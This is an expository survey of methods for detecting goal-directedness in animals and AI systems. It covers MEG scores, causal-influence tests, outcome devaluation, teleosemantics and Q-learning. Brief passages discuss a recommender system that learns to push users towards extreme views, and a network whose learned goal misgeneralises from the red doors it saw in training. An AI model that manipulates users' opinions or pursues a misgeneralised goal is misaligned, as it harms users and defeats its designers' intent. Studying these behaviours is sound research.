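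The goal that best predicts behaviour can therefore be narrower than the one that produced the policy. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that a high score shows only that behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function, not that this function is the agent's own. An experimenter could learn more by blocking the nearest squares and seeing whether the agent headed for the others. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists conditions under which such experiments could in principle identify a goal, though few real systems come close to meeting them. The observer must see everything relevant and be free to design new environments, and the agent must act optimally and generalise perfectly to those environments.

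### Choosing what to measure

MEG depends heavily on which outcomes we consider. If the goal can include the system's own actions, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation, such as the twitching creature's, can get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues say this is why measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. The score may also be misleadingly low if the system is strongly directed at something nobody thought to measure. For a system that follows instructions, the variables have to include the instruction, because otherwise a perfectly obedient assistant could look as if it had no consistent goal.

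Excluding actions from the possible goals is not always enough. A mouse that always turns left because of a bad leg scores zero for the goal of reaching the cheese, which is equally often on either side, but gets the full 0.69 for the goal of being on the left. Being on the left is a result, but it hardly differs from the action of turning left. MEG compares the goal only with chance, so it cannot distinguish a mouse that wants to be on the left from one that can't turn right. A comparison with devices would help, because "always turn left" is about the simplest rule there is.

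Describing a goal more precisely causes a similar problem. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it would still come if it could only eat the cheese later. In a grid with one piece of cheese that the mouse eats at once, all these goals predict the same moves and get the same score. They suspect that such questions never run out, which is part of their argument that goal-directedness is not objective. Someone who only wants to predict the mouse's next move can leave many of these questions unanswered.

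Other agents make the calculation harder. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice racing for the same cheese. If one mouse sees the other move away from the cheese, it has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. We can treat the rival as part of the environment if its policy is fixed, but if each mouse adjusts its policy to the other's, we cannot predict either one separately, and the number of combinations to consider grows exponentially. The shop has a mild form of this problem if customers learn which complaints get refunds.

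Even with a single agent, calculating MEG requires both a record of behaviour and knowledge of what would have happened under other policies. Getting that knowledge usually means being able to run those policies, which the owner could do with simulated customers. MacDermott and colleagues expect the calculation to become impractical in large environments, and their experiments are small.

### The verdict on a frozen policy

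A frozen policy can get the highest possible MEG score, because MEG doesn't depend on whether the policy is still learning. A perfect mouse scores 0.69 for cheese whether or not its training has ended. AlphaGo's policy network would also do well by Orseau and colleagues' standard with frozen weights.

The score applies only to the situations in which we measured it. Suppose two frozen policies are identical except for their first move. One enters a corridor that leads to the cheese and follows it perfectly. The other enters a room it never visited in training and wanders at random. The first scores high and the second near zero, although each would behave like the other if we swapped their positions. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a system's real goals might be those that still predict its behaviour after such changes, but leave this to later work.

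The mouse with the swapped controls scores 0.69 both before and after the swap. If we count pursuit as positive and avoidance as negative, the second score becomes −0.69. By that standard the mouse has gone from pursuing cheese to avoiding it, although nothing inside it has changed.

We could instead say that the mouse still wants cheese but wrongly believes that the controls work as before, which predicts its movements equally well. MEG cannot represent this false belief, because it calculates what a pursuer would do from the real effects of its actions. Dennett's method can, and so can Orseau and colleagues', which allows an agent to have a mistaken picture of its environment. The false belief is easy to explain at first, since it was true throughout training. It is much harder to defend after a thousand failures, because under Dennett's rule we should credit the mouse with knowing whatever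 its experience has made available. The description "issue the command for the side the smell comes from" has predicted every command before and after the swap, and it doesn't involve a goal.

Jørgensen and colleagues also judge agency by prediction, but they exclude empty cases such as complete indifference. They count a system as a non-trivial agent only if its policy would differ between at least two possible arrangements of the rest of the world. The frozen mouse would fail this condition because its policy is the same whether the controls are normal or swapped.

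## Testing whether behaviour changes when its consequences change

Under the causal-influence account, the test is likewise whether a system's policy would change if its actions had different consequences. This way of thinking about goals goes back to wartime engineering. Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft device that would predict where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell could reach it. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that act to close the gap between the current state and an intended one.

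### Feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called this *negative feedback*, in which a system's remaining distance from its goal controls what it does next. A torpedo that homes in on its target has a purpose in this sense, because signals from the target correct its course. A clock has no such purpose, even though its maker had one and its movement is orderly, because it does not move towards a final state.

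A snake striking at a frog is a harder case because the strike is too fast for the snake to use anything it sees after the movement begins. Rosenblueth and colleagues still counted the strike as purposeful because the snake needs a signal from the frog at some point, if only to aim. We could also watch the snake for longer. If it keeps missing, it may learn to strike differently, even though it can't correct a strike under way.

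Feedback doesn't guarantee success either. Some patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, cannot bring a glass of water to their mouths. Their hands swing more and more widely as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to a machine that overshoots its target and then overcorrects by more each time. The patient is plainly trying to drink, so a system can have a goal and still move away from it.

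A goal may be directed at something that doesn't exist. If a salmon's home stream has dried up, the salmon cannot receive any signals from it, but reaching the stream still seems to be the salmon's goal. Okasha regards this as a problem for any definition of goals based on feedback alone.

### The marble in the bowl

Nagel looked for two signs of a goal. Behaviour is *plastic* if it can reach the same state by different routes or from different starting points, and *persistent* if it adjusts when something threatens to prevent that state. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates both with the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. The kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, and both change their rates when the animal drinks or sweats.

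But a marble in a bowl shows both signs of goal-directedness too. It reaches the bottom from anywhere on the side and rolls back if we flick it. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring a goal-directed system to depend on variables that are independent of each other, but did not make clear which variables he meant. Bedau considers six conditions that might exclude the marble and rejects them all.

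If a goal-directed system must have two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band counts as goal-directed, because gravity pulls on the bob while temperature changes the band's length. If it must have two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath still counts. Nagel later suggested that the system's own structure must create the balance between disturbance and correction. A steam engine with a governor meets this condition, since the engine no longer corrects its speed if someone disconnects the governor. But the marble in the bowl meets it too, since the marble stops returning if someone shatters the bowl.

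Bedau concludes that the marble lacks value, since its return to the bottom of the bowl need not do anyone any good. If a marble in a bowl served as an animal's organ of balance, the same rolling would benefit the animal and be part of a system with a goal. This difference in value may explain why we would speak of goals only in the second case, but it can't help us predict how either marble will move, because both roll in exactly the same way.

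The causal-influence account excludes the marble without any condition about complexity or value, because the marble rolls down whatever we arrange to happen when it reaches the bottom. The same is true of the bob of even the most elaborate pendulum. But the kidneys seem to fail the test too. If removing water somehow made the blood more watery, they would presumably keep removing it, as the thermostat keeps running the rewired heater. The kidneys, the standard example of a goal-directed process, would then have a goal only if we count the evolution that shaped them as part of the process.

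This is a serious problem for anyone who is sure that the kidneys' regulation of water is goal-directed. Nagel was not always so sure which processes are goal-directed. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* quotes a 1961 passage in which he pointed out that people before Newton had regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed.

### Optimizing systems

Another option is to count the marble as having a goal. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points, called its basin of attraction, towards a small set of target configurations, despite disturbances. A ball in a valley qualifies. So does a sealed chamber containing builders, materials and a blueprint, because if someone removes a wall, the builders put up another one. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, because moving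 one of them a few inches usually changes where they all come to rest.

Flint's clearest example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It starts with a guess, x = 1, and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)². The slope at 1 is −4, so with a step size of 0.001 the next guess is 1.004, and the guesses gradually rise towards 1.414. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the slope there is 84, the next guess is 2.916, and the guesses fall back towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. This one has limits, since changing the guess to −1 would send later guesses towards −1.414.

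Flint suggests three ways to compare optimizing systems.

- **Robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. A ball in a valley recovers from a push but not from a barrier. If we add a robot that wants the ball at the bottom, it can lift the ball over the barrier.
- **Duality** is how far we can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it acts on. We can do this for a robot moving a vase, but not for a growing tree.
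- **Retargetability** is whether a tiny change would give the system a different target. Changing a few numbers in the robot's memory could make it take the vase somewhere else, but no tiny change will make the ball roll to another place.

This definition describes optimizers well, which is all Flint needs, but it is less useful for identifying whose goal is involved. In an empty valley, the ball ends up at the bottom with or without the robot, and the definition applies to the valley, ball and robot together. Kenton and colleagues object that it doesn't specify which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment.

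### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues introduce their test with a mouse in the middle square of a row of three. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the direction it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese in two ways. It may reach the right-hand square and find the cheese there, which has probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. Or it may slip to the left and find the cheese there, which has probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. Its total chance is therefore 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. The table gives the results for other values of p and q.

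| p (moves as chosen) | q (cheese on right) | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |

The experimenter changes q from 0.9 to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough runs to learn about the change. A mouse passes if it switches from right to left, while one that can only turn right fails, even though the two behaved identically before. The change has to be big enough to make left the better choice. If the experimenter only made the ice a little worse, with p = 0.6, choosing right would still give a 58% chance of cheese, so both mice should keep choosing right.

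Changing p is a useful check on changing q, because a mouse that simply heads for the smell of cheese will switch sides when the cheese does, whether or not this helps it reach the cheese. When p falls to 0.25, the ice usually carries the mouse the wrong way, and if it keeps heading for the smell, it will reach the cheese on only a quarter of its runs. The swapped controls are the extreme case, where p = 0.

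The rock that happens to fit a pipe fails this test, since it stays the same size whatever we do to the pipe. Kenton and colleagues use the rock to criticise Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices, which considers only what a system actually does and so might mistake lucky behaviour for pursuit of a goal. The rock is probably a poor counterexample, because "stay put" is a very short device description. Their point about systems that make a single choice between two options is stronger. The description of such a choice is already so short that attributing a goal to the system couldn't shorten it much, but we can still see whether the choice changes when its consequences do.

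### Finding the agent in a diagram

Kenton and colleagues turn this test into a formal procedure. They start with *object-level variables*, which describe what happens on a particular run. For the mouse, these are its decision (D), its position (X) and whether it gets the cheese (U). Each also has a *mechanism variable*, which describes what determines its value. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness (p), the mechanism of U is the cheese's usual location (q), and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule.

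An experimenter can intervene on either kind of variable. Dragging the mouse to the left on one run changes X too late for the policy to adapt. Kenton and colleagues call this a *post-policy* intervention. Making the ice more slippery on every run changes the mechanism of X. This is a *pre-policy* intervention, which the mouse can take into account. The test for agents depends on interventions of this second kind.

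Mechanisms in nature usually don't respond to each other. Air gets colder with altitude, and this relationship would stay the same if a country had more mountains. But the mouse changes its decision rule when the ice or the cheese changes. The procedure looks for mechanisms that respond in this way.

1. **Draw the arrows.** To find out whether one variable directly affects another, hold all the rest fixed, change the first, and see whether the second changes. Repeat this for every pair, including the mechanisms.
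2. **Find the ends.** Take an arrow from the mechanism of some variable W to the mouse's decision rule. Stop W from affecting anything further on. If the rule still responds to changes in W's mechanism, the mouse may care about W for its own sake.
3. **Check the reason.** Now stop the mouse's decision from affecting anything. If the rule goes on responding to W's mechanism, it isn't responding because of what the decision achieves. If it stops responding, and the arrow also passed the previous step, the arrow is *terminal*.
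4. **Label the variables.** A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

For a mouse that wants the cheese, getting it passes both checks. Nothing in the diagram comes after the cheese, so there is nothing to cut off in step 2. For step 3, the experimenter can set p to 0.5, so that the mouse's choice has no effect on where it ends up. A mouse that wants the cheese then has no reason to respond to the cheese's location. A mouse that just follows the smell will still turn towards the cheese, so its arrow is not terminal.

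The mouse's position fails step 2. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse is, a mouse that wants cheese will stop adapting to the ice, because it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

This separates means from ends, which MEG has trouble doing. To find out whether the mouse wants cheese only to be full, we could feed it equally well whether or not it gets the cheese. If it still adapts to the cheese's location, it seems to want cheese for some other reason. The shop's owner could run a similar test by arranging for the manufacturer to repay every refund and recording this in the assistant's notes. An assistant that refuses refunds to protect the shop's profits should then refuse fewer, while one that cares about low refunds in themselves should refuse as many as before. But the owner would have to word the note carefully, because the assistant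 might take it as an instruction to be generous.

The procedure can also reveal influence that people have overlooked. Everitt and colleagues considered a content recommendation system that might learn to push users towards extreme views, because extreme users' clicks are easier to predict. They proposed rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts, and concluded that it would then have no incentive to change anyone's views. Kenton and colleagues reply that engineers often build such a model from past clicks, which already reflect how recommendations changed people. If people's opinions responded differently to recommendations, the model would predict different clicks and the system would learn to recommend different things, so by this test it is influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

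Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right diagram, but only under strong assumptions. Every agent must always make the best choice available and break ties in the same way each time. The experimenter must be able to replace each mechanism with any other. Different agents must also have different utilities, because the procedure merges a robot and a person into one agent if both act only for the person's benefit. It can also miss an agent that benefits only through another agent's reaction to its policy, such as someone who does favours purely to get favours in return.

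### Rats and levers

Animal psychologists have been running a very similar test, called *outcome devaluation*, for decades. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then paired the pellets with injections of lithium chloride for some of the rats, which made those rats ill and put them off the pellets. Other rats had the same injections, but not paired with the pellets. When the rats could press the lever again, those that had learnt to dislike the pellets pressed it less.

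The final stage is an *extinction test*, in which pressing the lever no longer produces pellets. If it did, a rat could press, taste the nasty pellet and gradually learn to stop, even if it had never pressed for the sake of the pellets. Without pellets, it can't learn this way. To press less from the start, it has to combine two things it learnt separately, that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets are now bad.

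A less unpleasant version lets the animal have its fill of the reward before the test. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed a lever for a flavoured drink. They had 45 minutes to drink that flavour before one test and a different flavour before another. They drank similar amounts both times, so they should have been about equally full. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had been working for.

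Adams found that rats respond to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* reports that researchers have repeatedly found the same pattern in animals and people. Psychologists call the moderately trained rats' lever pressing a *goal-directed action*, and they call it a *habit* when rats keep pressing for food they no longer want. The two groups might look much the same during training, since both press the lever and eat the pellets.

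Sensitivity to devaluation doesn't always decline with training. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats were insensitive to devaluation after two and eight sessions, sensitive after 16, and insensitive again after 31. The usual account predicts the change between 16 and 31 sessions, but not the early insensitivity. The early presses don't look like ordinary habits, because the rats had not yet learnt to prefer the lever they had trained on to an unfamiliar one. A failed devaluation test can therefore mean either that an animal has not yet connected the action with the outcome or that it has stopped taking the outcome into account.

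Other rats have stayed sensitive for much longer. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes rats that, after at least 100 sessions of pressing a lever for alcohol, still pressed less if they drank some beforehand. Some rats became more sensitive over time and others less. By contrast, *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports that insensitivity can develop within a few sessions when the lever slides into the cage at the start of each trial. The rats may come to react to the lever appearing instead of thinking about the food.

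The schedule of rewards probably matters too. Pressing faster brings more food if a pellet arrives after a certain average number of presses, but makes little difference if pellets become available only after intervals of varying length. Rats tend to form habits more readily on the second schedule, where their actions have less effect on the outcome. The rats that worked for alcohol were on the first, which may be one reason they stayed sensitive.

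Devaluation, such as making the cheese taste bad, changes how much an animal wants the outcome but not what the action does. Dickinson therefore proposed a second criterion, which Okasha discusses. If food stops depending on one action and starts depending on another, the animal must be able to learn this. Okasha thinks this criterion is too strict, because an animal could act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to work out new causal relationships. On the causal-influence account, however, this ability is central, because an animal that could never learn an action's new effects would be as stuck as the mouse with the swapped controls.

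The two tests can give different results for a rat with a habit. It fails the extinction test, but if pressing the lever kept producing pellets it disliked, it would probably stop eventually. Kenton and colleagues allow a system to adapt over many runs, so by their standard this rat could still be an agent. The extinction test is stricter because the rat must adjust before it experiences the new consequences of pressing the lever.

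### Choosing the variables and spreading the news

Kenton and colleagues' procedure starts from a list of variables that someone has already divided into events and mechanisms. A critic might say that making this division is harder than the test that follows. Once we have decided that a certain part of a system is its policy, testing whether it adapts is relatively easy, but nothing in a brain or a computer is labelled "policy".

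Kenton and colleagues use repetition to separate mechanisms, which govern each round of a process, from events, which happen within a round. In their example, a program repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. Its rule for choosing in the second round depends on what it picked and won in the first. If we change the odds in both rounds, its first-round winnings tend to change, and so does its second-round rule. We can then leave the first round's events out of the diagram and draw an arrow straight from the odds to the rule.

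This works well for mice in grids and programs that play the same game many times. It works less well for someone deciding whether to emigrate, who may face the choice only once. People can also change their whole approach halfway through a round because of a single event, so the line between a policy and one of its decisions isn't always clear.

The answer also depends on which variables the diagram includes. Kenton and colleagues imagine a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer, which someone then builds. If the diagram includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the procedure labels the blueprint a decision and accuracy its goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer itself becomes the decision. If we leave out accuracy instead, the designer's goal appears to be the thermometer.

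These results are consistent. Someone decided to make this thermometer to get accurate readings, and each diagram leaves out part of that explanation. But a missing variable can mislead us about a system's ultimate goal. If the diagram omits fullness, a mouse that eats only to be full will appear to want cheese for its own sake.

Even the number of agents the procedure finds can depend on how detailed the diagram is. Some reinforcement-learning systems contain a *critic*, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an *actor*, which uses those predictions to choose actions. In a detailed diagram, the procedure finds two agents, an actor trying to choose actions the critic rates highly and a critic trying to make accurate predictions. In a simpler diagram with only the action, its effect on the world and the reward, it finds one agent trying to get reward. Someone who draws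 the critic as an agent but the actor as a mechanism could wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to affect the world. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the choice of variables.

The most practical difficulty is that a system can't respond to a change until it finds out about it. People are easy to test because we can tell them, but the mouse on the ice has to learn from its results. After the cheese moves, a mouse that keeps choosing to go right will get it about three times in ten instead of seven. A few unlucky runs could have happened before the move too, so a few failures don't show that the cheese has moved.

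Testing every pair of variables also takes a lot of runs. The mouse's diagram has only six variables, counting the mechanisms, but they form 30 ordered pairs. Even if each variable had two settings, the other four could be set in 16 ways for each pair, so the simplest version of the procedure could need 480 comparisons, each based on many runs. Kenton and colleagues mention that faster methods exist, and claim only that the experiment is possible in principle and under some assumptions.

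In practice, experimenters usually test one suspected goal with a few well-chosen changes. If the mouse switches sides when the cheese moves, switches again when the ice reverses its steps, and ignores the cheese when its choice makes no difference, its behaviour is very hard to explain without saying that it is trying to get the cheese. If it never switches, it may not want the cheese, or it may want it but not know that anything has changed.

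## Testing what the behaviour was selected for

A mouse may keep going right, even though the cheese has moved, because going right used to bring it cheese. On the historical account, that past gives the behaviour its goal, so the mouse's failure to adapt doesn't show that the behaviour has no goal. To test for a goal, we have to find out why the behaviour exists. We look at the alternatives that selection or training could have kept and ask which effect of the behaviour led to it being kept instead.

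With a trained network, we can sometimes test this by experiment. Engineers could retrain the mouse from scratch in grids where following the smell no longer leads to cheese. If the new mouse doesn't learn to follow the smell, reaching cheese was probably part of the reason the old one did. Evolution is harder to rerun, so biologists often have to rely on comparisons, such as checking whether plankton still sink by day in lakes that have long had no fish.

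### Functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* discusses a formula for functions that Wright proposed in the 1970s. The function of X is Z if X results in Z and X is there because it results in Z. For example, hearts pump blood, and animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping blood is the heart's function.

This formula counts too many things as functions. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. His grip continues because it lets the current through, but that isn't the grip's function. Wright later added that the effect must be beneficial in some way, which for evolved traits means adaptive. The formula also seems to rule out malfunction. If Joe's pineal gland is too damaged to secrete the hormone melatonin, melatonin doesn't result from the gland's being there, but secreting it is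 still the gland's function.

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided both problems by defining functions in terms of past selection. Neander defines an organ's function as whatever organs of that type did that both helped the organism's ancestors spread their genes and led natural selection to favour the genes for the organ. Joe's gland has the function of secreting melatonin because his ancestors' glands secreted it. Letting current through is not a function of the man's grip, because it never helped anyone's ancestors.

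A trait can also lose its function. Penguins' flippers descend from wings that evolved for flight but are no longer for flying. Some philosophers therefore count only recent selection when deciding what a trait is for.

A behaviour's function need not be its goal. Wright's plankton follow the light, but selection probably favoured this because it kept them away from predators. Okasha agrees that function and goal can differ when the benefit only accompanies the goal, as safety accompanies a certain level of light. He is less convinced by Wright's claim that the function can also be a later consequence of reaching the goal. Suppose a bird's dance attracts a mate, which leads to chicks. If selection favoured the dance for producing chicks, it also favoured it for attracting mates, so we could call either effect the function. Okasha thinks the choice is partly a matter of convention.

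The plankton may not be a clean example either. If dim water protects them because fish can't see them there, staying in dim light is a step towards safety, and selection favoured that too.

### How an inner state can be wrong

*Teleosemantics* uses functions of this kind to explain how a state inside an animal can be about something outside it. This matters for goals because a desire is about an outcome, and we need to know which one.

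If an inner state represented whatever caused it, no one could ever be wrong. The 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. On this view, her state represents "a cat or a small fox", so she hasn't made a mistake.

Functions allow for mistakes because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, but he saw a difficulty with certain ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that guide them down to sediment with little oxygen, and someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. When this happens, the magnets inside the bacteria have failed if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but have worked perfectly if it is to indicate magnetic north.

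Millikan and David Papineau look instead at how the animal uses the state. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) discusses vervet monkeys, which look up when they hear one kind of alarm call. Looking up helps if there is an eagle, so the call means "eagle". It would mean this even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls. Selection could favour a call that is usually wrong, because a missed eagle may kill a monkey, while a false alarm only makes it glance up.

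In general, suppose an animal responds to an inner state R with a behaviour B, and the function of B is to bring about an end E. Then R represents whatever condition would make B bring about E.

### What a desire is for

Papineau also holds that a desire is satisfied by the effect it has the function of producing, meaning the effect that led selection or learning to keep desires of that type. Thirst has the function of getting water into the body, so getting water into the body satisfies it. Beliefs then get their content from desires. If hunger and a certain belief together send someone to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because the trip would satisfy the hunger if there were food there.

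This test can attribute too many goals to a behaviour. Selection favoured thirst because drinking keeps an animal alive, which lets it reproduce. If each of these effects counts as a goal, then anyone who wants a glass of water also wants descendants.

Papineau replies that when we divide an organism into parts at a given level, each part has a *specific function*, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have. If someone drinks but their stomach fails to absorb the water, the thirst has still performed its function. This explains why thirst isn't a desire for descendants. It is less clear why thirst isn't a desire to reach for a glass, since reaching comes before drinking.

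New desires are also a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. Selection can't have favoured this desire if nobody had it before. Papineau could reply that John's desire combines older concepts, each of which has a history. He draws on Millikan's example of a chameleon on a branch, whose skin may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has been before. That shade still has the function of matching the branch, because selection favoured the system that produces it. But the encyclopedia notes that nobody has worked out this reply for desires in detail.

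### Flies, food and small dark things

A frog flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, many of which are flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked what would follow if all the flies where the frog lives, and nothing else there, were small, dark and moving. Any ancestor that caught flies would then have caught small dark things, and vice versa, so selection could not have favoured catching one over catching the other. Yet a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if its inner state means "fly", but not if it means "small dark thing".

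Millikan answers that the frog's state means "frog food", because catching small dark things helped ancestral frogs only when those things were food. Papineau gives a similar answer but prefers "flying insect". The frog's prey-catching system has done its specific job once it catches the insect, even if the frog then fails to swallow it.

Neander answers that the state means "something small, dark and moving". The frog's eyes and brain respond to size, darkness and movement, but they cannot detect whether something is nutritious, so selection can't have favoured them for doing so. On this view, a healthy frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet, but a frog with brain damage makes one when it snaps at an experimenter's hand.

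These answers break Fodor's tie by looking at causes. Flies fed the frogs because they were nutritious, and the frogs noticed them because they were small, dark and moving. But both facts help explain why selection kept the behaviour, and would still do so if some flies were large and some small dark things were dirt. We still have to choose between them, and some philosophers think the frog's case has no right answer.

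Hubinger and colleagues imagined a network that raises the same question. It learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Training rewarded it for reaching doors, so on an account like Millikan's it is looking for doors. If the network detects only redness, then on an account like Neander's it is looking for red things. To predict where it will go when the doors are blue, we need to know what it responds to. The record of its rewards doesn't show this, because every door in training was red.

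Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show that a state's function can be very different from what an animal seems to want. A mutation makes some kimu like the sight of red, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state represents the absence of snorf. But if someone puts a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will walk towards it.

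Papineau thinks the theory's answer is less strange than it looks. If the state only makes kimu avoid snorf, he finds it natural to say that it represents safety from them. If kimu also used it to find apples, for example, it might well represent red. Either way, to predict where the kimu will go, we should ask what sets off their walking, and we can't learn that from its survival value.

### The duplicate in the swamp

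The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an exact physical duplicate of himself, Swampman, that forms by chance in a swamp. Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets the family and pours himself a drink. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learnt anything. If functions come only from past selection or learning, his heart isn't for pumping blood, and on standard teleosemantic theories he doesn't want the drink.

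The predictive and causal-influence accounts can avoid this result. We could predict that Swampman would reach for the glass, and he would reach somewhere else if someone moved it.

Some defenders of teleosemantics accept that Swampman has no beliefs or desires. Neander argues that we are used to complex, useful-looking organs having functions, and that this habit misleads us when we imagine one that arose by accident. Papineau argues that teleosemantics is a theory of what representation is in the actual world, as chemistry is a theory of what water is, so an imaginary case can't refute it. He accepts that a real Swampman would. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, argues for a compromise on which Swampman's states can come to have content, provided they persist for the right kind of causal reason.

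A computer version would be a file of random numbers that happened to match the weights of DQN, the Atari-playing program. An ordinary copy of DQN's file is different, because its weights come from DQN's training. Butlin denies that a network that learns to imitate DQN is an agent. Papineau's appeal to the actual world helps less with this case, because engineers could really build such a network.

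### From functions to actions

Hearts have functions but no goals, so a historical account of goals has to specify what kind of history produces a goal. Dretske answered that an action is behaviour governed by thought, which requires learning. An output counts as an action if it meets three conditions.

1. **Correlation.** The system has an internal state that goes along with some feature of its surroundings.
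2. **Learning.** The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. **The right explanation.** It learns this partly because the state goes along with that feature.

Suppose a bird pecks at pellets of various colours and finds that the red ones taste good. It has a visual state that occurs when a red pellet is in front of it, and it learns to peck when in that state because the state correlates with red pellets. Pecking a red pellet is therefore an action.

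Dretske required learning partly to exclude things like thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. The plant presumably has an internal state that varies with the season and causes the change, but it didn't learn this response. Dennett asked why learning should matter when evolution or design can set up the same connection. Butlin accepts the requirement for the sake of argument but acknowledges that it needs more defence.

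Butlin's own objection is that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training it received a picture, gave each category a probability, and received the correct label. Gradient descent then adjusted its weights to make that label more likely next time. For example, AlexNet developed internal patterns that correlate with pictures of pandas, and learnt to answer "panda" when they occur. It learnt this because of the correlation, so it meets all three conditions. But AlexNet has the function of classifying pictures much as a heart has the function of pumping blood, without pursuing anything.

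AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training only compares each answer with the correct one. Butlin therefore proposes that a system is an agent if at least some of its responses depend on its inputs because of a process that involves learning and is sensitive to *instrumental value*. This means the process uses information about how outputs lead to later inputs, and has the function of increasing some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole series of steps. Butlin also intends this as an account of having a goal.

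### How later rewards change earlier choices

DQN's learning method, called *Q-learning*, has this sensitivity. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After each move, it calculates how far its estimate was from what it has now found out:

error = R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the program has just received, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the action that currently looks best there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The program then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one.

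An example game starts at a fork. Going left earns 1 point and ends the game. Going right earns nothing but leads to a ledge, where jumping earns 10 points and ends the game. In this example, γ is 0.9, all estimates start at zero, and the program corrects half of each error. The table shows three games in which the program goes right and then jumps.

| Game | Error for going right | New estimate for going right | Error for jumping | New estimate for jumping |
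|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

In the first game, going right earns nothing and leads to a situation whose estimated value is still zero, so the estimate for going right doesn't change. Jumping then earns 10 points, and the estimate for jumping rises to 5. In the second game, going right still earns nothing, but it now leads to a situation with an estimated value of 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the estimate for going right rises by half of that, to 2.25.

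The estimate for going left cannot rise above 1. So after the second game, whenever the program picks the move with the higher estimate at the fork, it goes right and gives up a guaranteed point. Going right has never earned a point by itself, and its estimate is higher only because of what it leads to. With more games, the estimate for going right approaches 9, which is 0.9 times the 10 points for jumping.

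Other methods can meet Butlin's condition without passing value back one step at a time. A program can play many complete games, average the total reward that followed each action, and choose the actions with higher averages. But a program that finds the best route using a map supplied by its programmer is not an agent on this view, because it doesn't learn.

Butlin also generally excludes programs that learn which of several slot machines pays best, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. This exclusion is hard to accept, because such a program would move to another machine if someone changed the odds, and so would pass the causal-influence test for pursuing winnings. Butlin's condition may be a better account of pursuing something over several steps than of having a goal.

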